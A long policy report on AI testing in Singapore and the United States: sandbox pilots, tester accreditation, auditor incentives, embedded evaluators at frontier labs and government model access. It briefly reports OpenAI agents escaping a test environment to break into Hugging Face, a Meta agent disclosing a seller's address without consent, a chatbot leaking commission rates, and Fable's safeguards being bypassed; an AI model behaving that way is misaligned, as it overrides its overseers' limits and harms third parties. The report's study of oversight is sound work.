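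IMDA's 2026 guide to testing agents draws partly on lessons from the sandbox, AsiaOne reported. Mohammed Rahim, a data executive at Standard Chartered, told Andrews that the pilot also let the bank compare its testing approach with other firms'. Months later, the bank was still trialling its email tool while it applied what it had learned.

Because the government does not see the results, it cannot work out from the programme which kinds of product fail most often, whether newer ones do better or whether companies fixed what the testers found. People who write standards need to know which test methods work best, but the government cannot tell this from case studies, where a method that found 40 serious faults can look much the same as one that found none.

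Test results are occasionally made public. *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at the Personal Data Protection Week* (Teo, 2025) describes a test by the firm Vulcan of a manufacturer's chatbot that helps staff answer customers' questions about products. When Vulcan asked in Mandarin, the chatbot revealed sales commission rates, from which a customer could work out how much further the price might fall. The case shows the value of testing, because the manufacturer, which Teo did not name, learned of the leak before it did any damage. Outsiders cannot tell whether the case was typical. When results are published only with a company's agreement, the public is more likely to hear about faults that testers caught in time than about faults that a company chose not to fix.

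IMDA could have learned more while still keeping the companies' secrets, for example by asking testers for anonymous counts of failures by type of risk. With only 17 products, some companies would have been easy to identify, so this would have worked better as the programme grew. In February 2026 MDDI told Parliament that testing standards and technical solutions were still developing. That is a fair reason not to impose pass marks yet, but also a reason to collect results, since standards are hard to develop without them.

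In July 2026 IMDA tried another way to get more information to users, publishing its voluntary *Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots*. These ask deployers to give users an "info card" that covers a chatbot's uses, its safety, its handling of data and ways to report problems. Deployers can say how they know their safeguards work, but they need not publish any scores. The guidelines also exclude chatbots that only a company's own staff use, and 12 of the pilot's 17 products were for staff. In September a member of Parliament asked whether the government would make disclosure compulsory for sensitive uses, such as healthcare. MDDI called the guidelines "a voluntary baseline" and said it would consider the harms involved and how well existing measures dealt with them.

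### A hiring tool tested for bias

Mind Interview, a Taiwanese company in the pilot, sells employers a tool that scores candidates' answers to three interview questions. The tool shows the scores to hiring managers but not to candidates. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Fairly AI x Mind* (2025), the testing firm Fairly AI invented candidates who differed in sex, race or both, but gave them the same answers. The Starter Kit later described a similar method, called perturbation testing. Because a language model can score the same answer differently from one run to the next, Fairly AI repeated the test several times and used statistics to work out how many runs it needed.

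Fairly AI compared the groups by their impact ratios, a measure used in New York City's Local Law 144, which governs automated hiring tools. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Eightfold's *Responsible AI* (2026) explains that when a tool scores people without selecting any, an auditor can replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores at or above the overall median.

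The case study gives no results, so suppose a hypothetical tool passes 30 per cent of women and 45 per cent of men. The impact ratio for women is 30 divided by 45, or 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Fairly AI used the same threshold, so this tool would fail. It would have to pass at least 36 per cent of women to reach 0.8.

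A tool can break the rule by chance when few people are tested. With 20 women and 20 men, the tool would have passed six women and nine men, a gap that could easily be luck, but with 1,000 of each it would have passed 300 women and 450 men, which could not plausibly be luck. The rule also allows quite large gaps, since a tool that passed 360 of 1,000 women and 450 of 1,000 men would just meet the threshold.

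That tolerance makes some sense for real applicants, whose answers differ for many reasons, but less in Fairly AI's test, where every candidate gave the same answers. A ratio of 0.85 would pass that test, even though the tool would be scoring some people lower only because of their sex or race.

Testing with identical answers also misses any bias in how the tool scores different phrasing, and people from different backgrounds may phrase equally good answers differently. The tool can also transcribe video and audio, but the pilot did not test that step, so the results would not show whether it transcribed some accents poorly. Fairly AI treated security as out of scope because the tool was for internal use, but the model reads answers written by outside candidates, who could try to hide instructions in them.

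The test's design was still reasonable. The UK government's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge key findings* says that organisations need demographic data to detect bias but find it hard to collect, and using invented candidates solves this problem. The document also says that organisations lack guidance on choosing a measure of fairness, so it was sensible of Fairly AI to borrow one from an existing law.

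If the real ratio had been 0.67, Fairly AI and Mind Interview would have known, but IMDA and the Foundation would not unless one of the companies had told them. An employer considering the tool could ask for the result and refuse to buy without it. A rejected candidate could hardly do the same, because she would not know her own score. In July 2026 MDDI told Parliament that employers who use AI must still meet the fair-employment requirements of the upcoming Workplace Fairness Act. A ratio of 0.67 would be very useful to an applicant who complained under that law, but only if she knew about it.

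New York's law requires employers to publish a summary of a bias audit before they use such a tool. Eightfold, which sells an AI interviewer, has posted on its website an audit that the firm BABL AI signed in July 2026. But Eightfold ran the tests itself and BABL AI audited them, whereas in Singapore an outside firm ran the tests. Candidates in New York therefore get more information, but from a less independent test. A government could ask for both independent testing and publication.

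Companies can advertise their participation in the sandbox even without results. The case study *SAVOS, the Agentic AI Hiring Ally* describes Asenion's test of Savos, a hiring agent that impress.ai makes and offers to governments and large companies. In *Savos featured in AI Verify Foundation's Global AI Assurance case studies* (2026), impress.ai wrote that large customers increasingly expect this kind of scrutiny before they use AI in important decisions. Less careful customers may accept the company's participation as enough reassurance without asking to see what Asenion found.

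### From model safety to application reliability

Based on its work, the Foundation argued that most efforts to test AI had focused on the safety of general-purpose models, and called for a shift to the reliability of the complete applications built on them. One reason was that the seriousness of an error depends on where an application is used. A made-up answer is worse in a clinic than at an office help desk. The other reason was that an application is more complex than a model, because it connects the model to a company's data and systems, and each connection can fail.

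The leak that Vulcan found in the pilot involved the manufacturer's commission rates, which testing the underlying model alone could not have revealed. A general score for the quality of summaries might give every fact in a colonoscopy report equal weight, although a summary with the wrong number of polyps could be useless to the doctor. Companies in Singapore also build many of their products on models from elsewhere. They cannot retrain those models, but they can change what data the product receives, add filters or have a person check the output. Application tests show them where such changes are needed. Teo pointed out that people would not use a car or a household appliance that nobody had properly tested, yet AI applications "are being used on us" without proper testing.

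However, a product that reliably does what its deployer intends is not safe if it causes unacceptable harm to anyone, including people the deployer never considered. A hiring tool that marks women down by the same amount every time is consistent, and an employer who never checks for bias may be happy with it. The difference between reliability and safety also affects what testers count as a failure. At Changi Airport, testers measured how often the chatbot refused questions it should have answered. Refusing to help a traveller find a gate is a failure, but refusing to help someone break into a computer network protects people who are not the deployer's customers.

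Recent accidents with AI agents support both kinds of testing. Chee reported that Meta's Muse agent gave a buyer on Facebook Marketplace the home address of the seller, a man in Canada, and arranged a visit without telling him. An application test with a few realistic sales might have caught this. Chee also reported that OpenAI's agents escaped from their testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online store of AI software, to complete a task. OpenAI was still testing these agents itself, so deployers had no finished product to test.

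Many applications also use the same few models, so a dangerous weakness in one model may affect every product built on it. Each deployer can try to filter the weakness out, but only the developer can repair the model. Under the sandbox's rules, ten deployers could find the same weakness in separate tests, and each could keep it between itself and its tester. IMDA would know from the case studies which model they had used, but it would have no reports of the failures to compare.

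The Foundation called work on models "necessary, but not sufficient", and the Singapore AI Safety Institute continues to test models. The Foundation's case for more application testing is strong if such testing supplements model testing. The case is weaker if attention moves away from models, because deployers have little reason to buy model tests and a private market is therefore unlikely to supply them.

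## Accrediting private testers and deciding who pays them

A deployer that wants an outside test must first find a competent firm. In May 2026, according to Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB, 2026), the AI Verify Foundation said businesses found this difficult because there was no clear definition of a qualified AI testing firm and specialists were scarce. The Foundation decided to accredit testers itself. Accreditation can assure a buyer that a firm knows how to test, but it is much weaker evidence of how the firm behaves when the client that chose it, and may hire it again, would prefer a good result.

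### How the accreditation programme works

Josephine Teo announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme on 18 May 2026. Md Nur reported her saying that deployers "naturally ask the question: who can I trust as a tester?" The Foundation then worked with companies to refine the scheme and launched it on 14 October.

AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* describes a technical check and a company check. Only firms that sell testing as a service can apply, which excludes companies that sell only test software. In the technical check, a firm states which tests it can do, and the Foundation compares that claim with guidelines such as IMDA's Starter Kit for applications. In the company check, the Foundation looks at the firm's track record, commitment to doing business in Singapore, finances and capacity to take on work. It also checks that the firm can do what it advertises.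 Firms pay nothing for accreditation, which lasts 12 months. They must then apply for renewal and may face updated standards.

The first five firms to pass were AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. IMDA's chief executive said at the launch that each is recognised only for particular kinds of testing, according to AsiaOne. A firm that is good at catching a chatbot's made-up answers may never have attacked an AI agent, so a buyer needs to check what a firm's accreditation covers.

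The Foundation also warns buyers that a test by an accredited firm covers only the agreed risks at one point in time. It does not cover later updates, or risks that arise when the product connects to other companies' systems. If a firm tests a chatbot in March and the deployer switches to a newer model in June, the March report does not cover the newer model.

Accredited firms may get introductions to customers and can contribute to testing standards. The government gets a larger pool of testers without employing them, and a way to define good testing at a time Teo described as "still very early days" for standards. GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) reports that the Foundation wanted a "meaningful and practical bar". Those two aims can conflict, because a bar high enough to separate good testers from poor ones may leave buyers with few firms to choose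 from.

Testing firms can also seek accreditation elsewhere. In August 2026 CREST, a membership body that accredits cybersecurity firms, launched an accreditation for those that test AI systems. According to *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026), it too was meant to help buyers judge a tester's expertise. If several schemes compete, firms may choose the easiest to pass, unless buyers learn which is hardest.

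### Experience or a head start

Md Nur's report shows that all five firms were among the seven that had expressed interest by May. The other two, Advai and Ernst & Young, may not have applied in time. At least four of the five (AIDX, PwC, Resaro and Vulcan) had also tested products in the 2025 pilot. The Foundation built the accreditation programme on what it learned from the sandbox that followed.

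The overlap is partly a sign of competence. The pilot's testers had to test real products, and the Foundation could read about their methods. A newcomer with no clients can offer only weaker evidence of its ability. But the Foundation did not see the pilot's results, so it knew more about the firms' methods than about how many faults the firms had found.

The pilot also gave these firms a head start. Applicants need a track record, and the Foundation had helped the pilot's testers find clients. The technical check relies on the Starter Kit, which IMDA based partly on lessons from the pilot, so these firms had helped set the standard they later had to meet. Accreditation can now bring them more customers and a longer track record. Testers from abroad must also show a commitment to business activity in Singapore.

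The scheme limits this advantage because applying is free, accreditation expires after a year, and IMDA has encouraged other experienced firms to apply. Taking part in the pilot did not guarantee a place, since most of its 16 testers were not in the first batch. The renewals due in October 2027 will be more informative than the first batch. If newcomers have joined by then and a weak firm has lost its place, competence will have counted for more than arriving early.

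### Conflicts of interest

The criteria the Foundation published before the launch do not address conflicts of interest. They do not limit how often a tester may work for the same client, or require it to disclose other business with that client. The Foundation may ask about conflicts when it assesses a firm, but a buyer can't tell from the published list whether it does. The Foundation has promised to keep refining the criteria.

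International standards for certifiers are more explicit. ISO/IEC 42006 applies to bodies that certify how organisations manage AI. India's accreditation board, NABCB, checks these bodies against its *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), which forbids them to let "commercial, financial or other pressures" compromise their impartiality. It also requires their top management to have a policy for managing conflicts of interest. ISO/IEC 17021-1, a more general standard, forbids certifiers to sell consultancy on the kind of management system they certify.

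A similar ban would affect some of Singapore's testers. Resaro sells executive training and advice on managing AI risks, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, and PwC is a consultancy. If a bank buys advice on making a chatbot safe and then hires the same firm to test it, a bad result reflects poorly on the firm's own advice. But what the firm learned while advising might help it find faults. In a market this small, a reasonable compromise would be to let firms sell both services, but not to the same client for the same product.

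The Foundation has a possible conflict of interest too. Resaro describes itself as a premier member, so a firm that benefits from the Foundation's recognition also has a vote on its strategy. This doesn't mean that Resaro had a say in its own accreditation. CREST also accredits its own members, and its public *Conflict of Interest/Impartiality Policy* (2026) has a section on doing so. The Foundation could easily publish something similar.

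### Why the payer matters

Even a tester with no other business has a reason to please its clients. According to Resaro's website, a client describes its product, gives Resaro access to it, supplies some initial test data and says which governance framework it cares about. Resaro adds difficult cases and attacks of its own, then gives the client a report with recommended fixes. In an arrangement like this, the client chooses the tester, influences the test, pays for it and normally decides who else reads the report.

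A tester can go easy on such a client without lying. It can agree to leave out the most awkward risk, write mild prompts or suggest a lenient pass mark. Suppose two firms offer to test a company's hiring tool. One proposes to compare the tool's scores for men and women, and the other proposes to check whether its interview summaries are accurate. The company chooses which firm to hire, and although both reports could be true, the first is more likely to embarrass the company.

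How strong the temptation is depends on why the client wants a report. A hospital that needs to know whether doctors can rely on a summary tool loses by hiring a lenient tester, because its patients will suffer from the errors. A software company that wants a report to show customers gains from a favorable one. Resaro advertises to both kinds of client, offering "the independent evidence your board, clients, and regulators require". A tester's reputation also gives it a reason to be strict, but only if outsiders can find out who tested the products that later failed.

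### The Gujarat experiment

Some of the best evidence on what happens when companies pay their own inspectors comes from factory pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Many factories there had to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The auditors needed official certification, but each factory chose and paid its own.

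The researchers took 473 factories and put about half of them, picked at random, under new rules:

- The factory could no longer choose its auditor, because the programme assigned one at random.
- Auditors got a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent technical staff returned to a random sample of factories and repeated the measurements, a procedure called a back-check.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

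The other factories kept the old system, which was largely corrupt. Their auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, while the back-checks found that 59 per cent did.

Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The factories cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings, and the worst polluters cut theirs the most.

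Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly under the new one. The false reports therefore came mainly from bad incentives, not a lack of skill. Accreditation alone may not be enough to ensure honest reporting, since Gujarat's auditors were already certified. The experiment cannot show how well each change would have worked on its own, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together.

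### From chimneys to chatbots

An AI tester whom the client can drop faces the same kind of pressure as an auditor in Gujarat, but the effect may be weaker in Singapore for now. Gujarat's factories risked penalties if a report showed too much pollution. Singapore's programme sets no penalty for a poor test result, and deployers can usually keep the report private, so they have less reason to want a false one. They would have more reason if customers or regulators began to insist on good results.

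Back-checks would also be harder to run. Gujarat's auditors compared physical measurements with legal limits, so a second team could measure the same chimney again. Under IMDA's kit, deployers set most of the pass marks, and testers write many of their own prompts. If one tester finds 6 unsafe answers to 300 prompts and another finds 30, the second may have written tougher prompts. If both used the same prompts on the same version of the product, and the same definition of an unsafe answer, the gap would be strong evidence that one of them had done poor work. For a back-check to be useful, the first tester therefore has to keep its prompts, the product's answers and its scoring rules.

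Leaving out a risk altogether is probably the more common way for a tester to please a client, and rerunning the prompts would not reveal it, so somebody also has to review the test plan. A reviewer who knew the hiring tool could ask why nobody had compared men with women. Reviewers will sometimes disagree about what a plan should include, because AI testing has few settled standards, but they can still catch an obvious gap.

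Random assignment only works if the testers can replace one another. Singapore started with five accredited firms, each recognised for particular skills, so some jobs may have only one suitable tester. Gujarat's random assignment would suit routine chatbot tests better than tests of a complicated medical agent.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Developers of frontier models have also tried letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive or undermine the people who control them, argued for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Its main point was that testers who see only the finished model arrive too late, because a model can cause harm while only the developer is using it, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Many risks also depend on the company's own procedures, and a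 model that recognises a test may behave unusually well. Apollo hoped to do this work itself, which gave it an interest in this conclusion, but the Hugging Face case supports it.

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR staff received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Under the arrangement described in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR sees information that the company will not publish because it could help attackers or competitors, and the public gets METR's evidence and conclusions. METR publishes its own reports, which Anthropic cannot veto, although it can require redactions. Anthropic says evaluators should neither hold shares in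 the company they evaluate nor depend on it financially.

Two METR reports from 5 November show how redaction rights can work in practice. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. Anthropic's right to redact did not stop METR from publishing this disagreement.

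Readers could check much less of the evidence than METR could. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These disclosures are much better than an unexplained gap, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement.

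*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, September 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a meaningful check, and that it has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

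METR's published disagreement is evidence that it can criticise Anthropic. But Gyges is right that access is weak when a company can withdraw it. Much like a fee, such access gives an evaluator that wants to keep it a reason to avoid some arguments with the company, even if the evaluator takes no money.

OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope.

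Apollo Research has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team is studying whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control. This includes checking whether training encourages such behaviour and whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as their developers intend. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the aim is to learn how well those tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without properly doing the task.

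The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo also obtained the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI's protocols cover disputes, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, none of which appear in the criteria Singapore published before its launch.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access. The pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the pilot did not meet Altman's pledge. The narrow scope may let Transluce learn more about one set of tests in six weeks than a team with a wider brief would, but it may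 also prevent an assessor from following up signs of trouble outside that scope.

### What a government could change

A government that helps pay for tests can set conditions. IMDA could, for example, limit the sandbox subsidy it planned in 2025 to deployers that accept a tester drawn at random from the accredited firms with the right skills. A deployer worried about its secrets could reject one firm, such as one that also works for a competitor, but could not choose the tester. If only one firm had the right skills, IMDA could at least review the test plan before the work began.

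The fee could come from a central pool, as in Gujarat. Deployers could fund the pool through a levy, but if the programme were voluntary, the levy would drive some of them away. Taxpayers' money would avoid this problem, but small deployers have a better claim to it than a large bank that could easily afford its own tests. Central payment would probably achieve little if deployers still chose their testers, because a tester would still need to please them to get the next job.

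The deployer needs the full report to fix the faults. The government could also receive it, as Gujarat's regulator did, or it could receive only anonymous counts of failures if sharing full reports would discourage companies from volunteering. Applicants scored by a hiring tool would still need a short public summary like the one New York requires.

The case for letting government officials read the full evidence is stronger at the frontier laboratories. Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that rival developers could use the information, and a government office does not compete with Anthropic. Officials could judge whether METR's evidence supported the conclusions, provided they could keep it secure and had the expertise to understand it.

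Somebody also needs to check the testers' work. If a second firm repeated one test in ten, the total cost of testing would rise by about a tenth, and no tester would know in advance which of its tests would be checked. The Singapore Accreditation Council, which already accredits laboratories, could use the results to decide whether to renew a firm's accreditation, with the Singapore AI Safety Institute advising on technical questions. The AI Verify Foundation is less suited to making that decision because it also wants the testing market to grow, and removing a well-known firm from a short list would be awkward.

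## How governments get access to frontier models

Most governments that test frontier models depend on the developer's permission, as METR does when it works inside Anthropic. They usually get it through a memorandum of understanding (MOU), a written statement of intended cooperation that normally has no legal force. The United States has such agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

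### Negotiating the terms

The US centre announced its first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. They gave NIST, the centre's parent agency, access to each company's major new models before and after public release. But the Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover every frontier developer.

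Under President Trump, the centre renegotiated both agreements. MeriTalk reported that the new versions reflect his administration's priorities, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a spokesperson who called the partnerships "ongoing". Outsiders can't compare the old terms with the new ones because neither text is public. The purposes NIST lists include encouraging companies to improve their products and helping the government understand "the state of international AI competition". The second is useful to officials who want American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones, but it does little to protect anyone from a dangerous model.

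The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. According to Axios, reports had appeared a day earlier that the administration was considering advance clearance of new models. The three companies had probably been negotiating for some time, but a developer that expects compulsory reviews has a good reason to sign up for voluntary ones. Developers also stand to gain from the agreements, which support testing in classified settings, where officials can use knowledge of weapons and foreign hackers that a company couldn't get elsewhere.

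### What developers share and when

Developers give the centre access to models before release, often with reduced safeguards, and the centre can continue testing them after release. Testers use the versions with reduced safeguards to see the worst a model can do, but they also need the normal version to see how hard its safeguards are to bypass.

The best time to test is less obvious. An early version may change so much that the results no longer apply to the finished model. Testing a nearly finished version gives more accurate results but leaves little time for fixes, and the company may have already planned its launch. At a meeting in August 2026, officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

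That choice leaves a gap that Apollo Research hopes to fill by putting evaluators inside the laboratories. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, a commentary from the think tank IAPS, Joe O'Brien notes that developers often use their most capable models internally long before release, and never release some of them. His colleague Theo Bearman adds that outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them.

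### Who tests and who learns the results

The centre's staff run the tests. Evaluators from other parts of government can join them, and also give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies. Developers also help. In June 2026 Anthropic promised to assign technical staff to work with government evaluators and to supply "a significant compute allocation". Such help is valuable to a centre with so little money, but it also makes the centre partly dependent on the company it is testing.

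The developer decides what to do about any problems testers find. NIST calls the results "voluntary product improvements", and its description of the agreements includes no deadline for repairs, no duty to explain why a company left a fault alone, and no power for the centre to stop a release. If testers found a serious weakness a week before launch, they could warn the company and other officials, but under the agreement the company would still decide whether to release the model.

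The public may hear nothing about the results. The centre used to publish some evaluations, including one of the Chinese company DeepSeek, but in August 2026 Congress began asking why the reports had suddenly stopped, ABC News reported. It makes sense to keep the details of an unrepaired weakness secret, but there is less reason to withhold a summary comparing a model's abilities with those of earlier models. Such a summary would help hospitals and power companies prepare and give attackers hardly any practical help.

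### What the agreements have delivered

The best evidence that the agreements work is the fixes that followed testing, such as OpenAI's changes to ChatGPT Agent and to its defences against biological misuse. Both accounts come from OpenAI, but they describe specific faults and changes, which makes them more convincing than a general claim that cooperation improves safety.

The total of more than 40 evaluations is weaker evidence. It shows that companies kept supplying models and that the centre kept working through a change of president, but not how many evaluations found a serious problem or how many of those problems the companies fixed.

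The two sides also share methods. Anthropic has offered the government its evaluations and testing tools, and the centre has drafted guidance that other testers can use. Companies seem to value a competent government tester. OpenAI, for example, asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. It may also hope that the existing arrangements will become the model for any future law. *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists OpenAI's partnerships with the American and British institutes among the "building blocks" for national rules, so terms that a company accepts voluntarily today could limit what Congress asks of it later.

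### The June order

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up a second route to early testing. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The NSA director decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". NIST has only a consulting role.

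The order also asks officials to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer could let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Because this period is counted back from the release to partners, the government could get access earlier than 30 days before public release, which is how press reports often describe the terms. If a developer planned to give a model to partners on 1 May and to the public on 1 June, the government could start on 1 April. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would also be within the order's terms.

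An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days before public release. EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, reports in *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* that industry representatives objected that this would delay their products. The final order gave them much of what they wanted. Delay also holds back defenders, who use new models to find and repair weaknesses, but nobody has shown that 30 days is enough for a thorough test.

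Bearman had two other objections. The order covers only hacking, although a model could also be dangerous because of the information it could provide about biological or chemical weapons. Its testing process also has no apparent role for independent evaluators, even though government staff may be unable to keep up with the number of new models.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or advance clearance. But it did not change other laws, and ten days later the government used one of them to force a model off the market.

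### The Fable dispute

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the government imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

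The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also stopped harmless coding requests more often. The US centre tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says the centre's researchers agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

If the old safeguards were already that strong, it's not clear why the government needed to keep Fable offline for 18 days. Anthropic's evidence suggests the danger was small, since several weaker models could find the same flaws and every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. But Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, and it is also the source for the centre's favourable verdict. A short public report by the centre would have helped outsiders judge whether the government had overreacted.

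Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting a common scale for rating ways round a model's safeguards. The proposed scale has four measures:

- how much ability an attacker gains beyond what existing tools already offer
- how many kinds of attack the technique works for
- how much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack
- how easily other people could find the technique.

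Governments have no agreed standard for when to step in, so a scale like this would be useful. Going by Anthropic's evidence, though, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure, and officials who relied on the scale might never have imposed the controls. That may be the right outcome, but companies that could lose sales if the government steps in shouldn't be the only ones to set the threshold.

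The dispute also changed what "voluntary" means for other developers. They can still refuse a test, but they now know that the government can take their products off the market. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), officials asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, and the government worked closely with the company before the model's debut on 9 July. Later that month, Google said it had given the government early access to a cybersecurity model.

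This threat could make companies more careful, but an administration could also use it for reasons unrelated to safety. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in 2026. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The company was also preparing to go public, which gave it another reason to avoid a fight with the administration.

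Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) described the result as an "ad hoc regulatory environment", in which the government's role in testing new models was still unsettled. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, but also called for binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. Such rules would protect the company from being singled out again and the public from a government that is lenient with companies it favors.

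### A framework the public can't read

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the order's deadline of 1 August. On 4 August they went through it with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The White House had no plans to publish it.

People briefed on the meetings described some of the framework to Axios. It covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review period, developers and officials would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access to it and log everyone who uses it. Several parts of the administration would join the review.

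The framework leaves out open models, which is hard to justify on safety grounds. When someone finds a weakness in a closed model, the developer can add a filter or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did. A developer can't take back an open model once people have downloaded it, so testing before release matters more. The best argument for leaving open models out is that the government can test them without anyone's permission once they are released, but attackers can download them then too.

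Industry may have influenced this decision. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that Nvidia's staff attended the August meetings, and that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who favours open models, had met Trump and the commerce secretary the week before. Nobody has reported what they said about the framework. The administration may also have had its own reasons, such as helping American open models compete with Chinese ones.

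Some of the secrecy is reasonable, because developers who knew the questions in the hacking test could train a model to do well or badly on them. But disclosing which models the framework covers, how long reviews last and who sees the results would not reveal the questions. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

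Secrecy also favours the companies that officials invited, since a large developer that has seen the rules can plan its launches around them. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the framework published. A smaller company that never saw it would have to decide whether to take part without knowing what it was agreeing to, a problem that Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* had raised before the meeting.

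On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration still hadn't released the framework. The non-profit Protect Democracy had sued for records and received 132 pages from the government. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, considered the framework only "very partly" revealed. The administration later declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

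### The accord and the blocked bill

On 29 September Trump met AI executives at the White House and sought a voluntary safety pact based on "self-policing", which left it to the companies to keep their promises. On the same day, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill that would have required developers to give the government access to new models 45 days before release. Under Trump's order, early access was voluntary and the period was 30 days.

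Proposals for compulsory testing continue. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, has introduced a Secure AI Development Act that aims to establish tests of frontier models before deployment, along with voluntary reporting of safety incidents. But IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* observed that Democrats, then in the minority, had little say over digital policy. Government access still depended on agreements that either side could abandon.

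### The centre moves closer to the White House

The centre had three heads in about half a year. In April 2026 the government hired Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic, as director and removed him after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST then also became acting director, and the centre still had no permanent director in November.

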